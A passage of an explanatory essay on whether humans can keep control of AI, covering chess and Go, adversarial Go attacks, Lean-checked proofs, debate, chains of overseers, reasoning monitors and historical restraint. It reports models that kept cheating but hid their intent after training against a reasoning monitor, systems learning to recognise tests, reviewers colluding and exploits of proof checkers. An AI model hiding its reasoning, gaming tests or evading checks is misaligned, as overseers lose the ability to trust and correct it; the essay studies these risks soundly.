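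Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The persuasion prediction now looks more doubtful. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity isn't clearly against the donor's interests, so the prediction could still hold for more harmful requests. But Narayanan and Kapoor had hoped that concerns about superhuman persuasion would prove unfounded, because AI would then be much easier to control.

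*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even the broad automation of human work that Narayanan expects would be highly abnormal. The objection is partly about wording, since he and Kapoor also call electricity a normal technology. But it matters for control, because AI, unlike electricity, makes decisions that people have to supervise.

### Chess teams

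Chess has an unusually long record of people working with machines that outperform them. The computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. He responded by promoting a form of chess in which players could consult a computer during the game, and for some years a player with a computer was stronger than either alone. Kasparov's *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) describes a 2005 online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters with more powerful machines. Kasparov thought they won because they were so good at directing their programs to examine the right positions.

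The human contribution shrank during the 2010s because the programs improved. Early programs misjudged some long-term plans and often gave conflicting answers, so a person who knew which one to trust could contribute. Later programs made fewer mistakes for a person to catch. No single match marks the end of the human contribution, and enthusiasts still argue about the date.

As with the claims manager, a player who overruled a program that rarely went wrong was likely to spoil good moves more often than he corrected bad ones. By 2025 even Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the human in such a team "can hardly do better than simply deferring to AI".

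They don't think most work will go the way chess did. In their view, machines beat people at chess because the game rewards very fast calculation, and few real tasks do. Chess also has a fixed goal, so nobody needs to decide what counts as winning. Those are good reasons to expect people to stay useful for longer in medicine or politics than in chess, where that period lasted between ten and twenty years, but not to expect them to stay useful for ever.

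People haven't lost control of chess, though. They ban computers from ordinary tournaments, and spectators still want to watch human players. This works because people value human chess for its own sake and because organisers can search players for hidden devices. An insurer's customers mostly want their claims paid and probably wouldn't pay extra to have a person handle them.

### Learning from machines, and beating them, at Go

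Professional Go players got better after machines overtook them. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a strong Go program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of their moves had changed little for decades, but it rose after 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Players also tried more new moves, and these tended to be better than earlier new moves.

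Part of the improvement may be imitation, because a player who memorises a program's favourite openings will score well when a program is the judge. But the players did more than copy, since they also broke with tradition more often and with better results. They still didn't catch up with the programs.

Schut and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people new chess ideas from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, they searched the program's internal workings for patterns missing from human games. They kept only those that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples, reasoning that people might be able to learn them too. Four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's answers and then tried new positions. All four did better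 on the new positions than on the first set.

The result comes from only four players, all among the best in the world, but it still supports Deutsch because it suggests that people can learn at least some of a superhuman system's knowledge. It is less reassuring for anyone who has to supervise such a system. The grandmasters learned a handful of ideas from a program that had stopped changing, after researchers had done a great deal of work to extract them. People overseeing a frontier model would have to learn faster than its developers replaced it.

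People can sometimes beat a superhuman system without fully understanding it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Amateurs could beat their program at ordinary Go, yet it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, a threat KataGo did not detect. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and, without a computer's help during play, won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo.

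Developers then tried to remove the weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against newly trained attackers. The new attackers still won 91% of games against a version of KataGo trained on examples of the attack, 81% against one trained through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and 78% against a system using a different type of neural network. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the original ring.

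Optimists are right that a machine may outperform every person at a task and still have a weakness that lets people defeat it. But Pelrine relied on another program, not just ingenuity, to find KataGo's weakness. That program played an enormous number of games against KataGo, which wasn't learning from them. Beating a system is also different from controlling it. KataGo's developers knew exactly what was wrong and still couldn't fix it, which is bad news for anyone who relies on KataGo.

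### Problems that respond to their solvers

An AI system that can predict what its overseers will do might change its behaviour when they change their tests, so a remedy that worked last month could stop working. Simon's examples, such as copper, don't adapt to people's efforts in this way.

People have already faced opponents that adapt to their defences. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, and hackers study each new defence. People have kept up with both, but only by working at it continually. However, bacteria can't plan, and hackers are no cleverer than the people who defend against them. No past opponent has both adapted to human defences and been much better than people at planning.

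Grace's argument that intelligence isn't the only source of power gives optimists a better answer. Money, allies, legal rights and other people's trust also matter, and AI systems start with little of these. Elephants, for example, are far cleverer than gnats but don't rule them. If people grant AI few rights and little access, a clever system may have trouble turning its ability into influence. But companies find agents worth paying for because they can act alone with a budget and passwords, and people's advantage shrinks whenever a company gives its agents that freedom.

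### Mistakes that people don't survive

People often learn from failure, but this works only if they can still act afterwards. Suppose one AI failure in a hundred is irreparable, and the failures are independent. People who need 20 failures to learn how to control AI have an 82% chance of getting through them without an irreparable one. If they need 100, their chance is 37%. The argument that human ingenuity can keep people ahead is therefore much stronger if people learn quickly from small failures, as Knight Capital failed to do.

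MIRI warns against assuming that a danger is manageable because a milder version was. It gives the example of someone arguing that supernovas are harmless because society already copes with hydrogen bombs. Losing control of a much more capable system might have little in common with the incidents of 2026.

People can also learn without failing, by working out the consequences in advance. Before the first nuclear test, physicists on the Manhattan Project calculated whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, and concluded that it couldn't. Deutsch would regard this as the normal way to deal with such a danger, since people can discard a bad theory without living through its results. But the physicists had a well-tested theory of nuclear reactions, and nobody has a comparable theory of what a large neural network will do after training.

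### Solutions that take time

Remedies often arrive long after the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor list American steamboats among the industries where competition once drove safety down and regulation later raised it. Steamboats reached the Mississippi in 1811, and their boilers soon began to explode. John Burke recounts in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966) that Congress passed a weak law in 1838 and an effective one only in 1852. People did solve the problem, but it took four decades, and passengers kept dying in the meantime. A similar delay would be far too long for AI if capabilities keep growing at anything like their current speed.

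Regulators can act much faster than that. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies that developed self-driving cars. Waymo, the most cautious, leads the industry. Cruise moved more aggressively, lost its licence to operate and was due to close in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a reputation for lax safety. Tesla, also aggressive, was facing lawsuits. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that better safety contributed to Waymo's success, though four companies are too few to prove it, and Waymo had other advantages, such as a very rich parent company.

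The case is a counterexample to the idea that competition always puts careful companies at a disadvantage. But it depended on a regulator that could take away a licence, and on accidents that happened in public streets where everyone could see them. Frontier companies don't need a licence to train a model, and the worst failures so far happened inside computer networks. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so their answer doesn't cover the race between states either.

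Another answer is that AI will speed up the search for solutions, including by checking other AI. That could shorten the delay a lot if AI companies use AI for safety work as eagerly as they use it to build the next model.

### Can ingenuity itself be automated?

Simon and Deutsch argue that people matter because they solve problems. If AI becomes better at solving problems than people are, the same arguments become reasons to expect that AI will get ahead and that people will no longer be what Simon called the ultimate resource.

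Grace replies that the right comparison is between AI acting alone and people who use AI, since each improvement in AI also raises what people can do. An artist in late 2022 could use AI to make pictures far faster than an artist in 2015, so a machine making art by itself would have had a much smaller lead over the later artist. Grace expects machines acting alone to keep an advantage in brief, fast tasks, where stopping to consult a tool takes too long. The time it takes to use a calculator matters little for a large decision, such as whether to buy a house.

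Narayanan describes the same contest as a race between people with AI and AI on its own, and he thinks people with AI can win. He argues that AI remains much better at tasks whose results are easy to check, and that originality is about as hard to check as anything. His group has tested this by giving agents research questions whose answers people had found but not yet published. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports that in the first two cases the agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists an essay on the subject subtitled "Early evidence from two case studies".

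That is some evidence that people still contribute judgement. But the comparison favours people only while adding a person improves the result, and in chess it no longer does. Nobody knows when research or management will reach that point, and people could bring it closer by letting their skills decay. Narayanan warns of a "dependence spiral", in which someone uses AI for a task they haven't mastered and then loses what little skill they had. He avoids this by learning a task before he hands it to AI, and he spends about ten hours a week learning new subjects and ways of working. As a professor, he can make time for this more easily than a claims manager can.

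Narayanan doesn't expect ingenuity alone to be enough. He says a future in which AI owned and ran companies would be dystopian even if the AI were perfectly aligned, and that people will need laws and politics to prevent it. He is probably right, but this concedes a good deal to the other side. People would stay in charge partly because they had agreed to forbid a more competitive way of running a company, and they would have to keep enforcing that agreement against anyone who stood to gain by breaking it.

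### What experts expect

Experts have split in much the same way. *The Future of Human Agency* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023) asked technology developers, researchers, business leaders and activists whether AI systems in 2035 would be designed to let people easily control most of the technology-aided decisions that affect their lives. Of the 540 who responded, 56% said no and 44% said yes. Pew Research Center, which ran the survey with Elon University, describes the 44% as people who "hope or expect" that outcome, so some of them may have been hoping for it rather than predicting it.

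The pessimists often argued that powerful companies and governments have little reason to give users more control, and that people choose convenience anyway. Paul Jones, an information scientist, observed that people can override a search engine's default settings but almost never do. Many optimists replied that laws, social norms and better public understanding have always followed new technology. Others thought businesses would protect people's control because customers would demand it. Robert Atkinson, who heads a technology policy institute, argued that a company couldn't sell a system that failed to improve people's lives.

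Both groups were therefore making claims about what markets reward, and they reached opposite conclusions. Their answers are a poor guide to how experts in general would vote, because the participants weren't a random sample and they replied in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The question was also about individual users, so someone could answer no because she expected companies to keep control while their customers lost it. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University thought the real question would be which humans are in control.

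In a more recent study that asked about competition directly, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. Over three rounds, the experts could read one another's anonymous reasoning and revise their answers. They estimated the likelihood of harm only for risks they knew well. Those who assessed competition between AI developers or states gave it, on average, a 16.6% chance (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments added no new precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so it could be far less severe than people losing control of AI.

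The estimate fell to about 7% when the experts assumed that companies and governments would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Such a large drop for fairly modest measures suggests that few of these experts would accept premise 4 in its strongest form. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of those measures short, so different experts may have imagined quite different policies.

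The experts didn't estimate how likely anyone was to make the effort. If that chance were 50%, the two figures would combine to about 12%. Saeri and colleagues doubt that developers under competitive pressure will do enough voluntarily.

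## Can people use AI to check AI?

People who can't read everything an AI system produces could use other AI systems to check it. This is the technical version of the reply from human ingenuity, and it depends on premise R3, that people can use AI to work on the remedies. The approach works best where checking work is much easier than doing it, because the checker can then be weaker than the system it checks. Otherwise people would need a checker as capable as that system, and they would have the same trouble trusting it.

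### Why checking can be easier than doing

A person looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 can try dividing it by each prime number in order, starting with 2. The 23rd prime, 83, is the first that works. Someone given the answer, 83 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. The difference in effort grows with the size of the number. For numbers of 600 digits, as far as anyone knows, the search can take existing computers longer than anyone could wait, while a phone can do the multiplication almost instantly. The person checking doesn't have to trust whoever found the factors or know how they did it.

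This works because a factor is a specific thing a person can check. Similarly, if an AI system reports a security flaw on line 40 of a program, a programmer can look at line 40. But if it reports that the program has no flaws, she has to check the whole program, which may be as much work as the AI system did. Much of what people want to know about AI is whether something is absent, such as harmful side effects in a plan or hidden aims in a model.

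Checking is also hard when results take decades to appear, as with a pension reform, or when people disagree about the goal. Some might judge a new school curriculum by whether it produces better engineers, while parents who want happier children may not care about that. Even when the goal is clear, an AI system trained to pass a check may learn to hide its faults from the checker.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

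Mathematics has the strongest checks of any field. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, says that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is ½. If true, it would tell mathematicians a great deal about how the prime numbers are distributed.

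Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument, rather than an ordinary written proof. According to his announcement, which thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he steered the work towards a combination of two ideas, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he acknowledged he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense".

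The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language's main library of mathematics, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof were correct.

They used four tests that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out nine days earlier in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. The code must state the right theorem, compile, prove that theorem and not a different one, and not exploit a flaw in Lean.

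The first test was unusually easy because Alpöge hadn't written the statement himself. It was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described the project that produced it. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Dozens of people compiled the code. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, which nearly all work in Lean assumes.

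A small program called the kernel does Lean's final check, applying only the rules of logic. Several other kernels, written by different people in different programming languages, also accepted the proof. Two of these kernels come with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided standard set theory is sound.

None of this required anyone to trust Claude. Even if it had been careless or dishonest, the kernels would still have rejected a step that didn't follow. The case is very good evidence that a simple, reliable checker can control the quality of work by a system that outperforms it, at least when the work is a proof.

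Human referees had done much worse with a far shorter proof. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees worked on it for four years and declared themselves 99% sure, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. Hales then set out to have a computer check the proof, which he estimates took about 20 work-years of labour in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026).

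### A correct proof that nobody understands

The checks establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they don't show people why. When Claude produced a smaller result about the zeta function in August, two of Anthropic's mathematicians examined its work to understand how it related to earlier research. The November proof was too long for that. A mathematician working full-time at 50 lines an hour would need more than 170 years to read it.

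Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions of the proof, both written by Claude. One has about 300,000 lines and prioritizes readability, and the other has about 76,000. Comparing the 76,000 with the original 17.4 million lines, as is usually done, slightly exaggerates the cut because the smaller figure excludes comments and blank lines. Including them brings the total to 113,000, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, which is still a reduction of more than 99%.

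Deleting unused code had saved only about 8%. Sernau got much further by expanding the definitions into one long argument, looking for steps to simplify, and then grouping the result back into definitions. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. He could make these changes safely because Lean would reject any version that no longer proved the theorem.

The compact version would take about nine months to read at 50 lines an hour. ITHome reports that no mathematician had yet read all of it. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has been writing an explanation with help from three companies' AI models, and an incomplete draft ran to 265 pages.

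People can rely on this proof's conclusion without understanding the proof, but they would need to understand it to judge where the research should go next. Researchers who only collected verified results could therefore leave that choice to AI as well.

### What people still have to read

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Buzzard gives an example on Xena that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem (aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3). Lean's natural numbers include zero, and his version doesn't exclude it, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean still accepts the statement as meaningful, and only an attempt to prove it would fail.

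A mistake in the other direction is more dangerous. Someone can prove a weaker statement than the one they meant, and the proof will pass every check. People have to catch this by reading the statement and all the definitions it relies on.

For the Riemann hypothesis, that meant one line on top of a trusted library, but in other cases it means much more. The AI company Axiom announced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. According to Buzzard, the definitions needed to state the theorem are contained in around 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult definitions carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

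People can also be misled more simply, by misunderstanding what was checked. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard found that in around 38 of 290 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper could easily have thought so.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues support large-scale formal proof but warn that rushing it is likely to do lasting damage. Their warning also applies to human control of AI. If AI writes both the definitions and the proofs faster than people can read the definitions, people will accumulate proofs without knowing what those proofs guarantee.

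The same limit appears in practical software. Ten AI agents built a file compression program and proved properties of it in Lean, according to a post by kirancodes about testing the result. The tests found two bugs. The proofs were sound, but both bugs were outside what they covered, according to the post's explanation as quoted in a Hacker News comment. One involved a property that nobody had specified, and the other was in the underlying software that runs Lean programs.

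### Why most decisions have no such statement

To use formal proof, the claims manager's employer would first have to turn its policies into precise rules. A rule such as "pay no more than the insured amount" is easy to write, but one such as "pay for sudden damage, not gradual wear" is much harder, and the insurer's lawyers may prefer some vagueness. Even with perfect rules, Lean could prove only that the insurer should pay if the pipe burst on Tuesday, and someone would still have to find out whether it did.

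Decisions about what is worth doing are even harder to prove right. A government choosing between a hospital and a railway could have AI verify every sum in the budget, and its ministers would still disagree about how to weigh an hour of travel saved against an extra year of life. If they assigned a number to each, they could prove which project scores higher, but they would then argue about the numbers.

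Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that skill at such proofs doesn't carry over to ordinary tasks such as planning a wedding. If so, people would keep an advantage in work that nobody can check, which might help them stay in control. But good automatic checks also make it easier to train AI. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. If he is right, checks will be strongest in the fields where AI is advancing fastest, and they may do little to help people oversee what companies then use that AI for.

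### Debate between AI systems

Scalable oversight is the attempt to help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided, usually by having AI break the problem down or point out what matters. In debate, one of the main proposals, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, who rewards the more convincing one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested this in *AI safety via debate*, hoping that lying would be harder than exposing a lie.

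A dispute about a sum shows how this could work. Suppose system A says an insurer's 1,024 payments add up to $3 million, and system B says they don't. The judge doesn't have time to add them up.

1. A must split the payments into two halves and give a subtotal for each.
2. The judge checks that the two subtotals add up to A's total.
3. If the total is false, at least one subtotal must be false too. B picks a false one.
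4. They repeat the process with that half, then with half of that half.
5. After ten rounds a single payment is left, and the judge looks it up.

The judge does ten small additions and reads one record, however cleverly A argues. Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can only do quick calculations can correctly settle a far larger class of problems through debate than by checking a written answer.

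Real debaters don't play perfectly, and B can pick the false half only if it knows which half is false. An AI system might build a long argument with a mistake that its opponent can't find, even though the opponent knows the conclusion is wrong. The judge then sees two systems that both sound confident and has no simple fact to settle the matter. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, after experiments with human debaters.

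Still, debate has worked in some experiments. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), language models argued over the answers to questions about a story that the judges could not read. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, against 60% without one. For weaker AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate.

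Those judges lacked information, which is different from lacking ability. The debaters could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were real. An accurate quotation from a chemistry paper is much less helpful to a judge who doesn't understand quantum chemistry.

### Chains of weaker checkers

People could also build up to a very capable system in steps. They would check a slightly stronger AI system until they trusted it, have it check a stronger one, and so on. No overseer would then have to judge a system far more capable than itself, but a failure at any step would make the whole process fail.

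Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how well this would work. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If an overseer has a net advantage of d points in a contest, its chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one time in eleven. Engels and colleagues took each model's general rating from public comparisons of chatbots. They then had models play games against one another, and rated each model separately on how well it could oversee and how well it could evade oversight. In each game, these ratings rose with general ability between a floor, below which a model was too weak to play properly, and a ceiling, above which more ability no longer helped.

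The overseer doesn't have to be more capable than the system it checks, because its task may be easier. Suppose bad plans are enough easier to spot than to hide to give the overseer a 400-point bonus, and it has to check a system rated 400 points above it. Checking that system directly succeeds 50% of the time. With one intermediate system halfway between them, each of the two steps succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps, each succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time. Adding steps therefore helps at first, but adding too many lowers the overall chance of success. Without the bonus, even two steps do worse than one, succeeding about 6% of the time rather than 9%.

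Engels and colleagues estimated how often a chain would succeed in four games. At a general gap of about 400 points, their estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a game of hidden identities), 10.0% for finding a flaw that a model had planted in code, and 9.4% for a war game about containing a rogue AI. The estimates fell further as the gap grew.

These results are a serious problem for any plan that relies on a chain of checkers alone. But they come from models that are now old, and a chatbot's popularity is a rough measure of its ability. The games also assume that the stronger system is working against its overseer. An honest system that only makes mistakes would be easier to oversee. Developers could also keep each step small by pausing whenever the gap got too wide, if competition allowed it.

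### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second model can read that reasoning for signs of trouble. This may reveal a plan to cheat before the model carries it out. It is one of the few ways to examine a model's intentions as well as its results.

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) found that reading a model's reasoning was much more effective than looking only at its actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. But a larger model could do the same task with less written reasoning than a smaller one, which left the monitor less to read. A company could use a smaller model and make it reason for longer, but that would take more computing power. OpenAI called the extra computing a "monitorability tax", and premise 3 suggests that companies will be reluctant to pay for it.

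OpenAI later warned that its models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable. This is a problem for R3, because one of the best tools for checking AI could become less effective just as people need it more.

Companies can also damage this tool by training models against it. In earlier experiments at OpenAI, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalized a model whenever its reasoning showed that it meant to cheat on programming tasks. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped writing down its intention. A monitor is therefore most trustworthy when nobody trains the model to satisfy it, although a developer who sees a bad thought will naturally want to train it away.

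### Can AI do the safety research?

Checking individual outputs can catch bad behavior, but it doesn't fix the cause. AI could also do alignment research, by finding out why a model misbehaves and how to stop it. Leike and Sutskever proposed this in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Their goal was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then run many copies of it. They planned to use AI to evaluate other AI, search for problems and test the results.

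Using AI to check AI is appealing because the number of safety researchers will grow with the danger. If a company can run 10,000 copies of a system that improves AI, it can run some of them on safety. AI already seems suited to parts of this work, such as finding flaws that are easy to confirm once found. Patrick Hulin found one in Lean's kernel with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes for July 2026, and the developers fixed it.

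Other parts of alignment research are much harder to check. Suppose an automated researcher reports that a new training method has cut a model's rate of lying on a test from 8% to 1%. The method may have made the model more honest, or it may have taught the model to recognise the test, and the score would be the same either way. People would need another test to tell which had happened, and if AI designed that one too, they would have to judge whether it was any good. The researchers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to make a similar judgement when they rejected the agents' results.

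This difference in how easily work can be checked could let safety research fall behind even while AI speeds it up. As an invented example, suppose that 60% of the work of making AI more capable is easy to check, but only 30% of alignment work is, and that AI does the easily checked parts ten times as fast. Capability research would then go about 2.2 times as fast (1/0.46), and alignment research only about 1.4 times (1/0.73). A company could make up the difference by moving people and computers to safety, but it would have to do so deliberately, because automation alone would widen the gap.

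### Checkers with the same blind spots

An AI reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the system it checks. Suppose an AI system makes 100 mistakes in its code and an AI reviewer catches 90% of them, leaving ten. A second reviewer that is equally accurate and makes independent errors would reduce that to one. But if 30 of the 100 mistakes come from a misunderstanding that all three systems share, neither reviewer will notice those 30. If each reviewer still catches 90% of the other mistakes it sees, the first leaves 37 in total and the second leaves about 31. Adding more reviewers with the same misunderstanding would never bring the total below 30.

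*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. It also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. AI reviewers can still be useful, but a company learns less when five models agree than when five independent experts do.

An AI reviewer that shares the aims of the system it reviews might knowingly let a harmful change through. Using a rival company's model as the reviewer would reduce this risk, though a company may not want to show it unreleased code.

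Lean's defenders take the independence of their checks more seriously than most. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* responds to the worry that one computer is just checking another's work by arguing that a bug in one version of Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, is unlikely to be in another. The kernel is also unlikely to share Claude's mistakes because, unlike Claude, it follows fixed rules and learned nothing from data.

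Even so, two independent checkers that each rarely fail by accident may fail together against a system that searches for their weaknesses. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance, and it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. An independent checker called nanoda didn't have that bug but had a different one. According to Lean's release notes, Kumar showed how a single false proof could exploit both.

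### Who checks the last checker?

If one AI system checks another, people may want a third to check the second, and this has to stop somewhere. In Lean it stops at the kernel, a program small enough for experts to read and for other people to rewrite from scratch. If two kernels disagree, that exposes a bug that neither would reveal alone, as Lean's developers (2026) point out. For the Riemann hypothesis, two of the last checkers had themselves been proved correct, assuming that set theory is sound, which mathematicians have relied on for about a century.

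Small flaws around the kernel also matter. In September, the security firm Trail of Bits found one that made a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appear on screen as checked, which would have fooled a user who looked only for the tick. *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the fault wasn't in the kernel, and that anyone who asked Lean to list the proof's assumptions, as recommended, would have seen an extra one.

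The Lean team fixed the kernel bug behind the Collatz "disproof" within an hour of receiving a clear report, according to the developers' account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. It helped that Kumar published his false proof and that nobody had reason to believe it. An AI system trying to exploit the same bug would have chosen a theorem that people expected to be true.

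A chain of AI judges has no equivalent of the kernel, because its last checker is either a large neural network, which nobody can read the way people can read the kernel, or a person with limited time. The claims manager's employer could test its AI reviewer by planting 50 false claims among the real ones. If the reviewer caught 45, the employer might estimate that it catches 90% of fraud. That estimate would hold only for the kinds of fraud the employer had thought of, and only if the reviewer couldn't tell which claims were planted.

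## Can the race be slowed enough for precautions to work?

Safeguards take time to build. Researchers have to find out why a model misbehaves and then check that their remedy works, and by then the company may have replaced the model. Slowing AI development would give researchers more time. Premise 4 implies that the extra time won't be enough, because AI will surpass people and escape their control whatever anyone does.

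### What "inevitable" could mean

Someone who calls this outcome inevitable may mean that it will happen eventually, that nobody can delay it, or that delaying it wouldn't help. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

AI may well surpass people eventually. Computers keep getting cheaper, and people rarely forget how to build something useful. A worldwide ban with only a 1% chance of collapsing each year would still have a 63% chance of collapsing within a century. But a century is a long time to work on safety, so someone can accept that AI will eventually surpass people and still expect precautions to determine how that turns out.

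OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed their own models in 2026, so the claim that nobody can delay AI is literally false. A more reasonable claim is that nobody can delay it for long enough, and some people who build AI seem to feel this way. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (the blogger thezvi) quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who says some of them want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. But if a company can't stop because its rivals would carry on, a rule that bound all of them could still work.

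A delay would help only if safety research continued during it. Otherwise, it would just postpone the danger. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to show the faults that matter. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study these problems directly. He believes an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong".

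### Five attempts at restraint

People have tried to limit dangerous technologies before, with mixed results. The table compares five attempts by how many parties had to hold back, what they gave up, and whether others could see them cheat.

| Case | Who had to hold back | What they gave up | Could others see cheating? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | A small research field | Some experiments, for a time | Mostly, because scientists publish | Held until better rules replaced it |
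| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 24 countries at first, later all | Cheap chemicals that had substitutes | Yes, from air samples | Largely succeeded |
| Human germline editing | Many clinics and laboratories | Little, for most patients | Often only afterwards | Mostly held, with a known breach |
| Nuclear arms control | Mainly two superpowers | Some weapons, but not deterrence | Yes, for missiles and silos | Late and partial success |
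| Biological weapons, 1972 | Dozens of states at first | A weapon that some still wanted | Hardly at all | The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |

In July 1974, biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the American research, issued guidelines the following year. Commercial pressure was low, since Genentech, one of the first companies to use the technique, began only in 1976. The scientists expected the research to go ahead, so the delay could be useful without preventing it.

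The Montreal Protocol limited CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer, could sell substitutes. Countries that joined restricted trade in CFCs with those that didn't, which made staying out expensive. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising again. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there acted.

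Germline editing changes an embryo's DNA in ways its descendants could inherit. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can screen embryos instead, so they lose little if doctors don't offer editing. But in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. Regulators learned of it too late to prevent the births, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

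Satellites let the United States and the Soviet Union count each other's nuclear missile silos. They first agreed to limit missile launchers in 1972, 23 years after the first Soviet nuclear test. That agreement didn't limit warheads, and the world's total kept rising until 1986, when it reached about 70,000. It has since fallen to roughly 12,000, partly because of later treaties that included on-site inspections. The last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals expired in February 2026.

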